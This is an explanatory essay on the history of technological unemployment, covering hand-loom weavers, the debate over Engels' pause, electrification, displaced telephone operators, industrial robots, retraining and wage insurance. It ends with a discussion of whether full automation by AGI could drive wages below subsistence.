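Hand-loom weavers kept their work in these years, and their number grew by almost a third between 1806 and 1820. But by the 1830s they were working perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for a fraction of what their predecessors had earned in four days. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1835 how much of a single food a weaver's whole weekly income would buy. The average for flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. An unemployment rate, had anyone calculated one, would have shown almost none of this hardship. Acemoglu and Johnson write that there was "no mass unemployment" in Britain as a whole.

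Their own dates suggest that the power loom was only one cause of the fall in pay they blame on it. Most of the fall had happened by 1820, when there was one power loom for every 17 hand-loom weavers. Power looms were hardly faster than hand looms in the first decade of the nineteenth century, and became up to seven and a half times as fast only by the mid-1820s. Weavers' pay would probably have fallen even without machines, because anyone could enter the trade and so many people did. In 1827 Parliament's Select Committee on Emigration blamed both a "superabundant population" and the change from hand looms to power looms, in an extract reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*. The power loom's clearest effect came after this fall, when it ended any chance that weavers' pay would recover.

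In 1820, factory workers earned about 124 pence a week, a quarter more than hand-loom weavers, yet few weavers moved to factories. Many hated the idea of factory discipline after years of choosing their own hours, and even those who were willing had few places to go. Weaving factories employed only 11,000 people in 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Machines already did most of the spinning, and no other trade in Lancashire was booming. Weavers continued to leave hand-loom work slowly until factories of all kinds expanded from the 1820s. Mokyr and colleagues accurately describe the transition as largely "a one-generation affair", but a generation is roughly the length of a working life.

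### Engels' pause

Weavers might have been unlucky in a country where most workers were doing well. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argues that they were not. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen's annual growth rates show when the change came:

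| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. The new methods of production needed mills, machines, canals and housing for workers. Demand for capital rose faster than its supply, which raised the rate of profit from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists saved and invested part of these profits. By about 1850 they had built up enough capital for the new methods to spread without a further shift of income towards profits, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

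He tested this explanation with a model of the British economy that reproduces the two phases fairly well. When he ran the model without the faster technical progress, the economy did not grow at all and inequality did not rise. When he ran it without population growth, the pause in wages disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many extra workers. In this model, wages stagnated because new technology and rapid population growth happened at the same time. After 1860 the population grew just as quickly, but by then there was enough capital for wages to rise anyway.

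Other historians doubt that there was much of a pause. Allen estimates that real wages rose by 12 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35 per cent and Gregory Clark 46.5 per cent. The estimates use different earnings figures and measure the cost of living differently. Clark concludes that workers gained more than capitalists did. Allen answers that even Clark's wage figures show a pause, though a milder one.

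*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) raises a more damaging objection because it keeps Allen's preferred wage series and changes only the output figures. With newer estimates of output, output per worker rose by about 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820, and real wages by about 12 per cent. Wages fell further behind after 1820 but had nearly caught up by 1850.

Crafts also disputes that capitalists gained at workers' expense. His argument depends on the difference between what workers buy and what their employers sell. Suppose a mill hand earns 10 shillings a week while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. The wage still buys the same amount of bread, but the employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay it. Workers spent most of their money on things like food, while British factories made goods that were rapidly becoming cheaper.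 Wages roughly kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what the country produced. Crafts finds that the labour share rose from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44 per cent. Profits also took a larger share of national income, but at the expense of landowners.

Crafts's figures show that productivity growth itself was disappointing, averaging a little under 0.4 per cent a year in the six decades after 1770. The famous inventions transformed a few industries, while most of the economy changed slowly. Meanwhile, the population was growing at more than 1 per cent a year. Crafts uses the earlier relationship between wages and population to calculate that this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, so even a small rise was a good result.

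Allen and Crafts agree that most workers' living standards improved very little over the first fifty years of industrialisation. Crafts has the better data on output, and his objection makes it hard to blame the slow improvement simply on machines taking income from labour. Neither suggests that machines left Britain short of jobs. In Allen's account, the problem was that Britain had too few machines for its growing workforce.

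### Electricity in the Great Depression

The question arose again in the 1930s, when American unemployment was very high and economists disagreed about how much machines were to blame. Ewan Clague, who later became commissioner of labor statistics, wrote in 1935 that industry was displacing workers faster than it could reabsorb them. He expected the surplus of older workers to disappear eventually as they aged and died. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, replied in 1939 that "our present unemployment has little to do with machines" and blamed a price system that was failing to create new jobs.

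This dispute is hard to settle from national figures, because the Depression destroyed jobs in firms with and without new machinery. Morin (2016), in *The labour market consequences of technology adoption*, found a way to separate the two causes in one industry. Electricity became cheaper in the early twentieth century, but its price fell faster in some states than in others. Hydroelectric plants were efficient from the start and had little room to improve, so power in states that relied on them began cheap and fell in price slowly. Coal-fired plants kept improving, so power in coal states started out expensive and fell in price much faster. Little electricity crossed state lines, so firms had to pay the local price.

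Morin then looked at plants that made concrete products. The products are heavy and harden quickly, so firms have to make them near their customers and can't move to wherever power is cheap. If concrete plants in coal states changed more than those in hydroelectric states, cheaper electricity was probably the reason. Morin digitised thousands of handwritten records of individual plants to make the comparison.

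Where electricity became cheaper, plants installed more electrical equipment per worker and each worker produced more. Total output did not measurably rise, so the plants needed fewer workers. Cheaper electricity explains about 15 per cent of the fall in employment at the plants, and the Depression and other causes explain the rest. Cheaper electricity had a larger effect in the counties where the Depression was worst, perhaps because hard times forced firms to adopt labour-saving methods.

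This is good evidence that a new technology destroyed jobs in the industry that adopted it. Concrete became cheaper, but customers did not buy enough extra to keep everyone employed, as Bessen's formula would predict for a product with a low price elasticity. The 15 per cent applies only to concrete plants and does not measure the effect on American unemployment as a whole. Builders could have spent their savings on something else, though in a depression they may well have held on to them. The study also doesn't follow the workers who left, so it cannot show how long they were out of work. It covers only 42 states, so other differences between coal and hydroelectric states could affect the result, although Morin checked several, including the 1920s housing boom and dam construction.

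Morin's later, broader study with Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2019), *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, concludes that electrification was a key driver of structural transformation in the United States, meaning the movement of workers from one part of the economy to another. That finding is compatible with the job losses at concrete plants.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

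Americans worried about automation again in the early 1960s, this time during a boom. *Automation and the State*, an article in Commentary magazine, said that output had grown by as much as 6 per cent a year without creating jobs for those who most needed them, "the displaced, the young, the unskilled". Workers were being displaced in mature industries such as cars, steel, food processing and clothing, which the article argued were unlikely to expand their sales enough to replace the lost jobs.

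Congress responded in August 1964 by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the report was meant to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Only two of the commission's 14 members were economists, one of them Robert Solow, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on economic growth. When Congress created the commission, about 5 per cent of the labour force was unemployed, roughly one percentage point more than the president's Council of Economic Advisers regarded as normal, and the rate was already falling.

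The pessimists of the 1960s were largely right about the industries they named, as Bessen's estimates for steel and motor vehicles show. They were wrong about the whole economy, because people found work in other industries. No obvious rise in unemployment followed in rich countries, so optimists now cite the episode as a false alarm. They give it too much weight, because the machines of the time did not replace any occupation as large as hand spinning within a few decades. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how an economy would cope with such a loss.

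### Where the saved labour went

The American unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, the same rate the Council of Economic Advisers considered normal in the 1960s. It had risen in recessions and fallen in recoveries, but sixty years of computers and industrial robots had not pushed it steadily upwards. Schneider and Vipond point out that over two centuries, economies have created more jobs than they have lost.

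People do work much less than they used to, however, and the unemployment rate hardly reflects this. In the most industrialised Western countries, the average worker put in about 2,950 hours in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998, according to estimates that Mokyr and colleagues cite. Working lives have also become shorter, as young people stay longer in education and older people retire. The share of American men aged 65 to 69 in the labour force fell from 87.3 per cent in 1880 to 78.8 per cent in 1920, while the share of men aged 40 to 44 rose from 97.5 to 98.0 per cent.

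Spencer's 15-fold rise in American output per hour over the same period amounts to almost four doublings, and workers took roughly one of them as shorter hours. The share taken as leisure looks larger when measured in hours. By 1998, a worker could have matched the yearly output of a worker in 1870 in about 200 hours, a saving of 2,750 hours. The average worker's hours fell by about 1,450, slightly more than half of that saving. Some historians believe that the working year had grown longer during the Industrial Revolution, so part of the fall after 1870 may simply have reversed that increase.

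Keynes expected people to take far more of the gain as leisure. In 1930 he thought that three hours of work a day would satisfy the human need to be useful, and that the hard part would be filling the rest of the time. His forecast was bold, but working hours were already falling. The working week in American manufacturing had dropped from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930. At that pace, it would have reached about 25 hours by 2015 and about 21 by 2030. The average American job still takes 34.4 hours a week, more than twice what Keynes predicted, with four years left in the century his forecast covered.

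The argument that shorter hours, longer schooling and earlier retirement are disguised technological unemployment is mostly unconvincing. It rests on the lump-of-labour fallacy and ignores how much richer people became. A clerk who can afford to retire at 62 is in a very different position from a weaver who can't find a buyer for his cloth, and by Küsters and Schneider's definitions the clerk is not unemployed.

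The argument is stronger for workers with little education. Between 1965 and 2003, the leisure time of Americans who had not finished high school grew by almost ten hours a week, while that of college graduates grew by less than one. Mokyr and colleagues note that part of this gap comes from less-skilled people having less paid work. Some of them may have wanted more hours of work than they could get, but their unwanted free time still counts as a gain in average leisure.

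None of these episodes produced permanent mass unemployment, and hand spinning is the only one with good evidence that a very large group lacked work for decades. Schneider regards it as unusual because spinning employed so many people and its productivity rose more than 100-fold between 1760 and 1830. He and Jonathan Jayes have since found other notable cases of machines replacing workers, some followed by long-term unemployment. American farming eventually shed a much larger share of the workforce than British spinning did, but this took most of a century, and other industries were growing quickly at the time. The spinners lost their work within a few decades, in villages with few other jobs.

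## What became of the workers who were replaced?

The parish surveys of 1834 show where women lacked work, but not what happened to individual hand spinners. A country's employment can recover because young people find different jobs, even if the people who lost the old jobs never find new ones. Finding out whether the displaced workers themselves recovered requires records that follow the same people for years, and such records are scarce before the twentieth century. One of the most complete studies of this kind covers American telephone operators.

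### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, operators connected every telephone call by plugging wires into a switchboard at the local exchange. The work grew faster than the network, because each new subscriber might want to call any of the others. Doubling the number of subscribers from 100 to 200, for example, raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. By 1920 about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so nearly 14 per cent of such women born around 1900 did the job at some point. AT&T, which ran most of the US network, soon became the country's largest employer.

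Mechanical switching let callers make the connection themselves by turning a dial. AT&T's engineers began recommending it for large cities in 1917, and by 1940 it served 60 per cent of the company's telephones. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover itself took a few minutes. Similar cities changed over at very different times. Lawrence in Massachusetts switched in December 1924, while Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

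Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to measure the machines' effects. They went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find when each city switched. They compared 261 cities that had switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not, all with at most 100,000 people in 1920. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so they allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes. They also checked that young women's employment had been changing similarly in both groups before the switch.

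After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Nearly 2 per cent of all the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in the city disappeared at once.

To find out what happened to the operators, Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next, ten years later. Most women changed their surnames when they married, which usually makes such tracing impossible. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore used FamilySearch, a genealogy website whose users attach census entries to the ancestors in their family trees. Someone who knows a grandmother's maiden name can link two records that a computer program would fail to match. They traced about 27,000 operators this way and compared them with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, so that local economic conditions would not distort the results.

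About a quarter of operators would normally still have been in the job ten years later. When a city switched, that share fell by 8 percentage points, or about a third. Very few of the others found different work in the telephone industry. Operators in cities that switched were about 4 points less likely to have any job ten years later, and those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely. Among those still working, about 10 per cent more had moved into a lower-paying occupation, and on average their occupations paid 5 or 6 per cent less than those of operators in other cities. The pay figures are typical earnings for each occupation, because the census did not ask about wages until 1940, so they would not show whether a woman earned less than usual in her new job.

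A 1933 report by the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor covers 78 operators in two cities who were replaced. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, such as shops, offices and factories. Many of them had been unemployed in between and then earned less. The other 27 were not working for the company or in another industry.

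The average losses look modest partly because most young operators would have left within a few years anyway, often to marry. The machines did the most harm to women who had made a career of the job, whose losses were larger than the 4-point average.

### Why later workers fared better

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The share of them working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job hardly changed (an estimated rise of 0.03 points). They did not stay in school longer or marry more often. This is good but not conclusive evidence of a recovery, because the margin of error, about 0.8 points either way, is just wide enough to include a fall in employment as large as the loss of operators' jobs.

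Some of the replacement jobs were also worse. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 and the share in restaurants by 0.8. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less. Women aged 16 to 20 moved mainly into restaurants, and the occupations they held paid about 2 per cent less on average than before.

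The productivity effect cannot explain the recovery. Telephone companies usually raised their charges when they introduced dialling, citing the cost of the equipment, so customers had no savings to spend elsewhere. Dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that the young women took jobs from other groups or lowered wages, although they might not have detected a wage change of up to 10 per cent.

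Feigenbaum and Gross argue that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. A doctor who wanted to hire a young woman to take notes, for example, no longer had to compete with AT&T, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. This fits the self-correcting process in *The Race between Man and Machine*, in which firms create new tasks for people when automation makes labour easier to find. But Feigenbaum and Gross did not see the same pattern in restaurants, where young women gained more jobs than in offices. New work therefore accounts for only part of the recovery, and the rest may have come from ordinary growth in demand for waitresses.

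The recovery was weaker in cities with a lot of manufacturing, probably because factories there mostly hired men. In the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch. Employers who are cutting staff have little reason to create new jobs for people replaced by a machine, so a machine that does little harm in a boom can do lasting harm in a slump.

Telephone operators also had advantages that other displaced workers may lack. Most were young, white and educated, at a time when employers often turned other women away. Office work was growing quickly, and the machines that replaced the operators did not threaten the office jobs that many of them moved into.

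### Industrial robots in America, Germany and Japan

Industrial robots are machines that firms can reprogram for different physical tasks, such as welding, painting and assembly. Economists know how many robots each industry uses but seldom where those robots are. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, therefore estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. If car makers add 10 robots for every 1,000 workers, and a fifth of an area's workers make cars, its exposure rises by two robots per 1,000 workers. They measured how fast industries in other countries adopted robots between 1990 and 2007, as NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* explains. Using foreign data helps to separate the effects of robots from those of local labour market events that might have led American firms to buy them.

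"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that each additional robot per 1,000 workers cut wages by 0.42 per cent and the share of adults with a job by 0.2 percentage points. If 60 per cent of adults work, there are 1,667 adults for every 1,000 workers, and 0.2 per cent of them is about 3.3 people, so each robot eliminates a little over three jobs. The areas most exposed to robots had not been doing worse than others before 1990, which makes it less likely that they were already in decline.

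Robots reduced US employment by about 400,000 jobs, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the research. That is only about 0.3 per cent of national employment, but the losses were serious in places that make cars and car parts. Each additional robot reduced employment in the local area by about six workers. The national loss per robot was smaller because cheaper goods created some jobs elsewhere.

Germany uses far more robots per worker than the United States, but the effect on jobs has been milder. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the American method to German areas between 1994 and 2014. It found that robots reduced factory employment by about half as much as in the United States, and that new jobs in services, especially services that local businesses buy from one another, fully made up for the loss. An earlier version, *German Robots*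 (2017), put the factory losses at two jobs per robot, or about 275,000 jobs in all.

German employers also spread the effects of automation differently from AT&T. Factory workers in areas with more robots tended to stay longer with their employers, who moved them to new tasks that often paid better. Young people starting their careers found fewer factory openings and took service jobs instead. More of them went to university instead of vocational training, so they may even gain in the long run. This resembles shrinking a workforce gradually by hiring fewer people. Employers could keep their existing workers because robots took over particular tasks and left other work to do in the factory, whereas a dial exchange removed nearly everything an operator did. Unions probably helped too, since Dauth and colleagues found that the factory job losses were concentrated in areas where unions were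 weak.

Average earnings among German factory workers hardly changed, because some workers' gains offset others' losses. Workers who stayed at their original plant earned more. Those who had to change plants or industries, or leave manufacturing, lost significant earnings and did not easily recover them. Two welders with the same training could end up with very different earnings because one employer kept its staff and the other did not. Machine operators and others in routine jobs did worse than managers and technical scientists, while a university degree by itself made little difference.

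In Japan, cheaper robots seem to have created jobs. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) studied the years from 1978 to 2017, using differences in how fast prices fell for different kinds of robot. When welding robots became cheaper compared with assembly robots, car makers gained more than makers of electrical machinery because they do more welding. Industries and areas that benefited from lower prices bought more robots and also employed more people. Price falls caused by better technology are a useful test because they are less likely to reflect how well a firm is doing than the firm's own decision to buy robots.

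The three countries' results may differ for several reasons. Japan's data begin much earlier, when robots did different tasks. German employers and unions had ways of keeping workers that many American areas lacked. German and Japanese manufacturers also export a great deal. If robots help them win orders from foreign competitors, some of the lost jobs will be abroad and will not appear in studies of German or Japanese areas. The Chinese households that Giuntella and colleagues followed had losses closer to the American pattern, so neither the good results nor the bad ones apply everywhere.

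### Why studies of firms look better than studies of places

Firms that buy robots often hire more people. This can be consistent with the American evidence, because their competitors may lose more jobs than these firms add. Suppose two factories in a town employ 100 people each. One buys robots, lowers its prices and grows to 110 workers. The other loses customers and shrinks to 80. Comparing the two factories would link robots to job growth, even though the town has lost ten jobs.

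Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The firms that bought robots increased their total hours of work by about 11 per cent compared with similar firms. But a firm's employment fell by 2.5 per cent when robot adoption among its competitors rose by 10 percentage points.

Adding these effects together, Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that robots were associated with a fall of 3.2 per cent in industry employment. Growth at the firms with robots added only 0.7 per cent, while losses at competitors took away 3.9 per cent. The gain was small because the firms with robots employed only a fifth of all manufacturing workers, and the largest of them grew by much less than 11 per cent. Some of those firms would probably have grown without robots, since managers who expect more orders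 have good reason to buy equipment. But the calculation leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries, so 3.2 per cent is not the loss for France as a whole.

Results for age groups can differ in the same way. Müller found no fall in employment for any age group or occupation after employers adopted robots. Turnover rose among low-skilled workers, and young people gained most from the new jobs. But Dauth and colleagues found that young people bore most of the loss of factory work in the German areas they studied. Both findings could be right if growing employers hire mainly young people while their competitors stop hiring.

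A study of areas therefore shows what happens to a town better than a study of firms does, because it includes local competitors and the cafés where their workers used to eat. Neither kind of study shows what happened to particular people. An area's employment rate can recover because newcomers take the new jobs, or because people who lost the old ones move away, as some telephone operators did.

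### How much do displaced workers lose?

Workers who lose a job usually lose far more than the wages they miss before finding another. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) cites three decades of research showing that displaced workers often lose substantial earnings and go long periods without work. Some of that research also links job loss to earlier death and to less education for the workers' children.

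In their own data on Americans who lost jobs to foreign trade, workers just under 50 earned an average of $68,630 in total over the four years after losing their jobs, or about $17,000 a year. The average includes people who found no work for much of that time. These workers lost their jobs to foreign competition rather than machines, but either can leave a person with skills that few other employers want.

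Workers whose occupations shrink lose much less on average. *Individual consequences of occupational decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) compared Swedes in occupations that later declined with similar workers in other occupations. The comparison could be misleading if abler workers had avoided occupations they expected to decline, so the researchers used data on workers' cognitive and other skills, and old employment forecasts to identify unexpected declines.

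Between 1986 and 2013, workers in the declining occupations lost no more than 2 to 5 per cent of their total earnings, which equals 7 to 17 months of average pay. They earned less while employed, worked for fewer years, and spent more time unemployed or retraining.

This is encouraging, because it suggests that most people can adapt when an occupation declines slowly. Many of these workers were probably never laid off, since some would have left anyway. But some workers could have had severe losses even though the average was small. If one worker in ten lost 30 per cent of lifetime earnings and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be 3 per cent. Edin and colleagues (2019) reported considerably larger losses among those who had started out with the lowest pay in their occupation. Sweden also offers generous unemployment benefits and retraining, so a similar decline could do more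 damage in a country that offers less.

The average loss is therefore a poor guide to how much help any one person needs. A government that gave every worker in a declining occupation the same small payment would spend most of the money on people who were coping well and too little on those who had lost their livelihoods.

### Retraining

Most politicians who worry about automation recommend retraining, but its record is mixed. Much of the American evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It required most participants to train for new work and paid them extended unemployment benefits while they trained.

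The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which argues for ending the programme of that name, cites an evaluation from 2012 and three earlier ones that found it did not improve participants' prospects. The Century Foundation, which supports the programme, accepts that participants in one evaluation were earning $3,000 a year less than other displaced workers after four years, but objects that four years is too short because some participants had spent two of them in full-time training. It cites a later study in which workers who received training earned $50,000 more over ten years than they would have without it.

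The objection is reasonable, because a worker who trains for two years has had only two years to gain experience in the new occupation by the fourth year, while someone who took the first available job has had nearly four. The later study also used a better comparison, between workers whose applications the government approved and those it turned down. Its results are good evidence that retraining can pay off eventually, but a 58-year-old may retire before it does.

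Hyman and colleagues point out two further limits of retraining. Workers need enough money to live on while they train, and they have to guess which occupations will be hiring when they finish. Research on many such programmes has also found smaller benefits for older workers, who lost the most when telephone exchanges were automated.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance helps displaced workers who take a job that pays less than their old one. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 or over could choose it instead of training. The government paid up to half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $40,000 a year to $32,000, for example, could receive $4,000 a year.

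Because of the age limit, Hyman and colleagues could use records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms to compare people who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with people who lost them just after. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which might lead some people to stop working. To allow for this, the researchers measured the change at 50 among workers the government had rejected for the programme, and subtracted it.

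Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years than workers just under 50, who were slightly too young to qualify. This advantage disappeared after four years, but by then the eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, or about a quarter, not counting the insurance payments. Most of the gain came from finding a job about three months sooner. The younger workers could still get training and extended benefits, so these results measure the effect of adding wage insurance to that help.

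Hyman and colleagues found no evidence that the subsidy for lower wages pushed workers into jobs that paid less. It did not help workers move from declining industries to growing ones, which some supporters had hoped it would do. It saved the government money overall, because the workers claimed less in unemployment benefits and paid more in tax.

The main advantage of wage insurance over training may be speed. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used data from Virginia and found that the two may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. A wage this year may matter more than a higher wage in five years to someone with a mortgage and ten years left before retirement.

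The details of a scheme seem to matter a great deal. Canada tried a more generous version that paid 75 per cent of lost wages for two years, but workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Many could not, and the effects were modest. Germany required people to apply before they started their new job, and few applied.

The American results come from people aged around 50 in a programme that covered a small share of displaced workers. If a government offered wage insurance to everyone who lost a job, some people would return to work sooner by taking jobs that others would have got, so the benefit per person would probably be smaller. Rewarding people for finding work quickly also does little for them when employers are not hiring.

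## Would the pattern hold if machines could do nearly every job?

Every machine in the historical record did some tasks and left the rest to people. The spinning mule made yarn but could not weave it, and the dial telephone exchange connected calls but could not take dictation. People who lost one kind of work, or at least the next generation, could look for another kind that machines still did badly. Economists who point out that machines have never caused permanent mass unemployment are generalising from these cases. None of them involved full automation, in which machines can do every economically valuable task at least as well as people and at lower cost.

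The pattern can still hold in new cases if the same causes are present, but those causes depend on people being able to do something that machines can't do as cheaply. When cloth became cheaper, customers spent the savings on other goods, which took human work to make. If machines made those goods too, customers would still spend the savings, but their spending need not employ anyone.

New kinds of work could be automated too. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat every job as a combination of very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. On their account, a new occupation only recombines old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of writing, reading and judging text. A machine that could do all the small tasks could do a new job as soon as somebody invented it.

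This shows only that the past is a poor guide to full automation, not that wages would collapse under it. Clague in 1935 and Commentary's writers in the 1960s also thought that the machines of their day had broken the old pattern, and employment recovered anyway. Their mistakes are a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a date for the break, though only weak evidence that it can never come.

### The comparison with horses

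Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, was another of these pessimists. In a 1982 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he observed that earlier machines had replaced muscle, while computers were taking over the work of the nervous system. Human labour had always been the principal factor of production, but he saw reasons to think it would not remain so. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that the role of workers would shrink as the role of farm horses had, "to the point where they were all replaced by tractors".

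Horses are a good comparison because their history also looked reassuring for a long time. Brynjolfsson and McAfee took up Leontief's example in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses* in 2015. In a passage that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reproduces, they note that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as the telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railways replaced the stagecoach. An observer in 1900 could have pointed to sixty years of evidence that machines did not reduce demand for horses. Then the internal combustion engine took over the hauling and ploughing that earlier machines had left to horses, and their numbers collapsed.

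Rising output per worker does not prove that workers are becoming more valuable. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable*, applied the usual measure of labour productivity, output divided by the number of workers, to farms that were replacing horses with tractors. If the harvest stays the same while the number of horses falls, output per horse rises every year and is highest just before the last horse goes.

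In slides for a talk, Brynjolfsson (2017) listed reasons people might fare better than horses. Lower prices increase demand, human wants have no limit, and some human skills are essential. People can also change the rules because, unlike horses, they can revolt.

Unlimited wants protect workers only if satisfying them takes human work. The evidence for essential skills is weaker than it once looked. Part of it was Bessen's remark that America had more bank tellers in 2009 than in 1999, but teller jobs began a long decline soon afterward. The power to change the rules is a much better reason for hope, because people could use it to vote themselves an income, but it gives no reason to think that employers would keep paying them.

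People can also do a wider range of work than horses, so they can retrain when machines take over their jobs. This is probably why the comparison has failed for more than forty years. This range would stop protecting workers only if machines could do all the other jobs too.

### Barnett's argument about wages

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect pay. By AGI he means technology that can substitute for human workers in all tasks, including physical ones and any that people have yet to invent. His argument relies on diminishing returns. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output that one more worker adds. AGI would add a vast number of workers, and if the supply of everything else stayed the same, each additional worker would add less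 output.

In a simple model, output is Y = K^a × (L + M)^(1−a), where K is capital such as factories and roads, L is human labour, and M is machine labour that substitutes for it perfectly. The wage is (1−a) × (K / (L + M))^a, so it depends only on the amount of capital per worker, human or machine. The table sets a at one third and starts with no machine labour. All the labour added after that comes from machines.

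| | Capital | Human and machine labour | Output | Wage | Human pay as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67% |
| Ten times the labour, same capital | 100 | 1,000 | 464 | 46 | 7% |
| Ten times the labour and the capital | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 7% |

With capital fixed, a tenfold rise in labour cuts the wage by about 54 per cent, although the country produces more than four times as much. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage doesn't change, but people's share of output still falls from two thirds to less than a tenth, because the new income goes to the owners of the machines and other capital.

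How fast capital grows partly determines which row is closer to the truth. Barnett points out that the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. Machine workers could therefore become plentiful long before the factories and transport they need. But they could also help build those things, so the shortage might not last. Technical progress also pushes wages up. In the middle row, technology that made all inputs about 2.2 times as productive would restore the wage to 100.

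Land and other natural resources are harder to increase. Suppose that labour, capital and land account for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of production costs. If labour and capital both grow tenfold on the same land, output rises almost eightfold and the wage falls by 21 per cent. Technical progress of 26 per cent would cancel this modest loss. On these assumptions, the fixed supply of land alone would cut wages by 95 per cent only if labour and capital grew about ten-trillion-fold with no technical progress.

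However, rents in this example rise almost eightfold while the wage falls, so an hour's pay buys only about a tenth as much land as before. That matters a great deal to workers who rent their homes and buy food grown on farmland, especially if data centres and power plants compete for the same sites. Wages would also fall faster if producers could not easily replace land and energy with other inputs, because land and energy would then make up a growing share of costs.

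The cost of running the machines sets a ceiling on pay. If a machine does a clerk's work for $4 an hour, no employer who cares only about cost will pay the clerk $20. Without such machines, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people who can't afford to eat die and labour becomes scarce. Barnett argues that AGI would replace this floor with the cost of powering a machine. Machines that never tire could probably do more work than a person for the same energy.

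Barnett is fairly optimistic about the years just after AGI arrives, when faster invention could push wages up. He is pessimistic about the long run because he thinks invention must eventually run out. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, output per worker would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This calculation convincingly rules out endless growth but is little help in predicting the next century. His one-in-three chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years, which he calls a guess, therefore depends mainly on how soon capital, land or energy becomes scarce.

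### Is AI capital or labour?

An obvious objection is that AI is a machine, and economists normally count machines as capital. Power looms and freight trains also replaced a great deal of human labour, but wages rose over the industrial era as capital accumulated. Barnett gets his gloomy result by counting AI as labour.

The wage in the small model depends heavily on whether AI is counted as capital or labour. If capital grows tenfold and machines add nothing to labour, the wage rises to 215, but if AI is added to labour instead, the wage falls to 46. Calling AI capital doesn't settle which result is right. A loom raised the value of a weaver because it needed someone to tend it, so extra looms made extra weavers useful. A robot that can tend looms, repair them and sell the cloth needs nobody, even if an accountant records it as capital. The objection therefore holds only while AI systems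 need people to direct or check them.

That point may be a long way off for some work. Patients may want a licensed human doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and a software engineer can become the manager of a team of AI programmers. Such moves into management could keep many people employed during a transition. But management is also a set of tasks, and if machines learn to do those too, the moves cannot continue forever.

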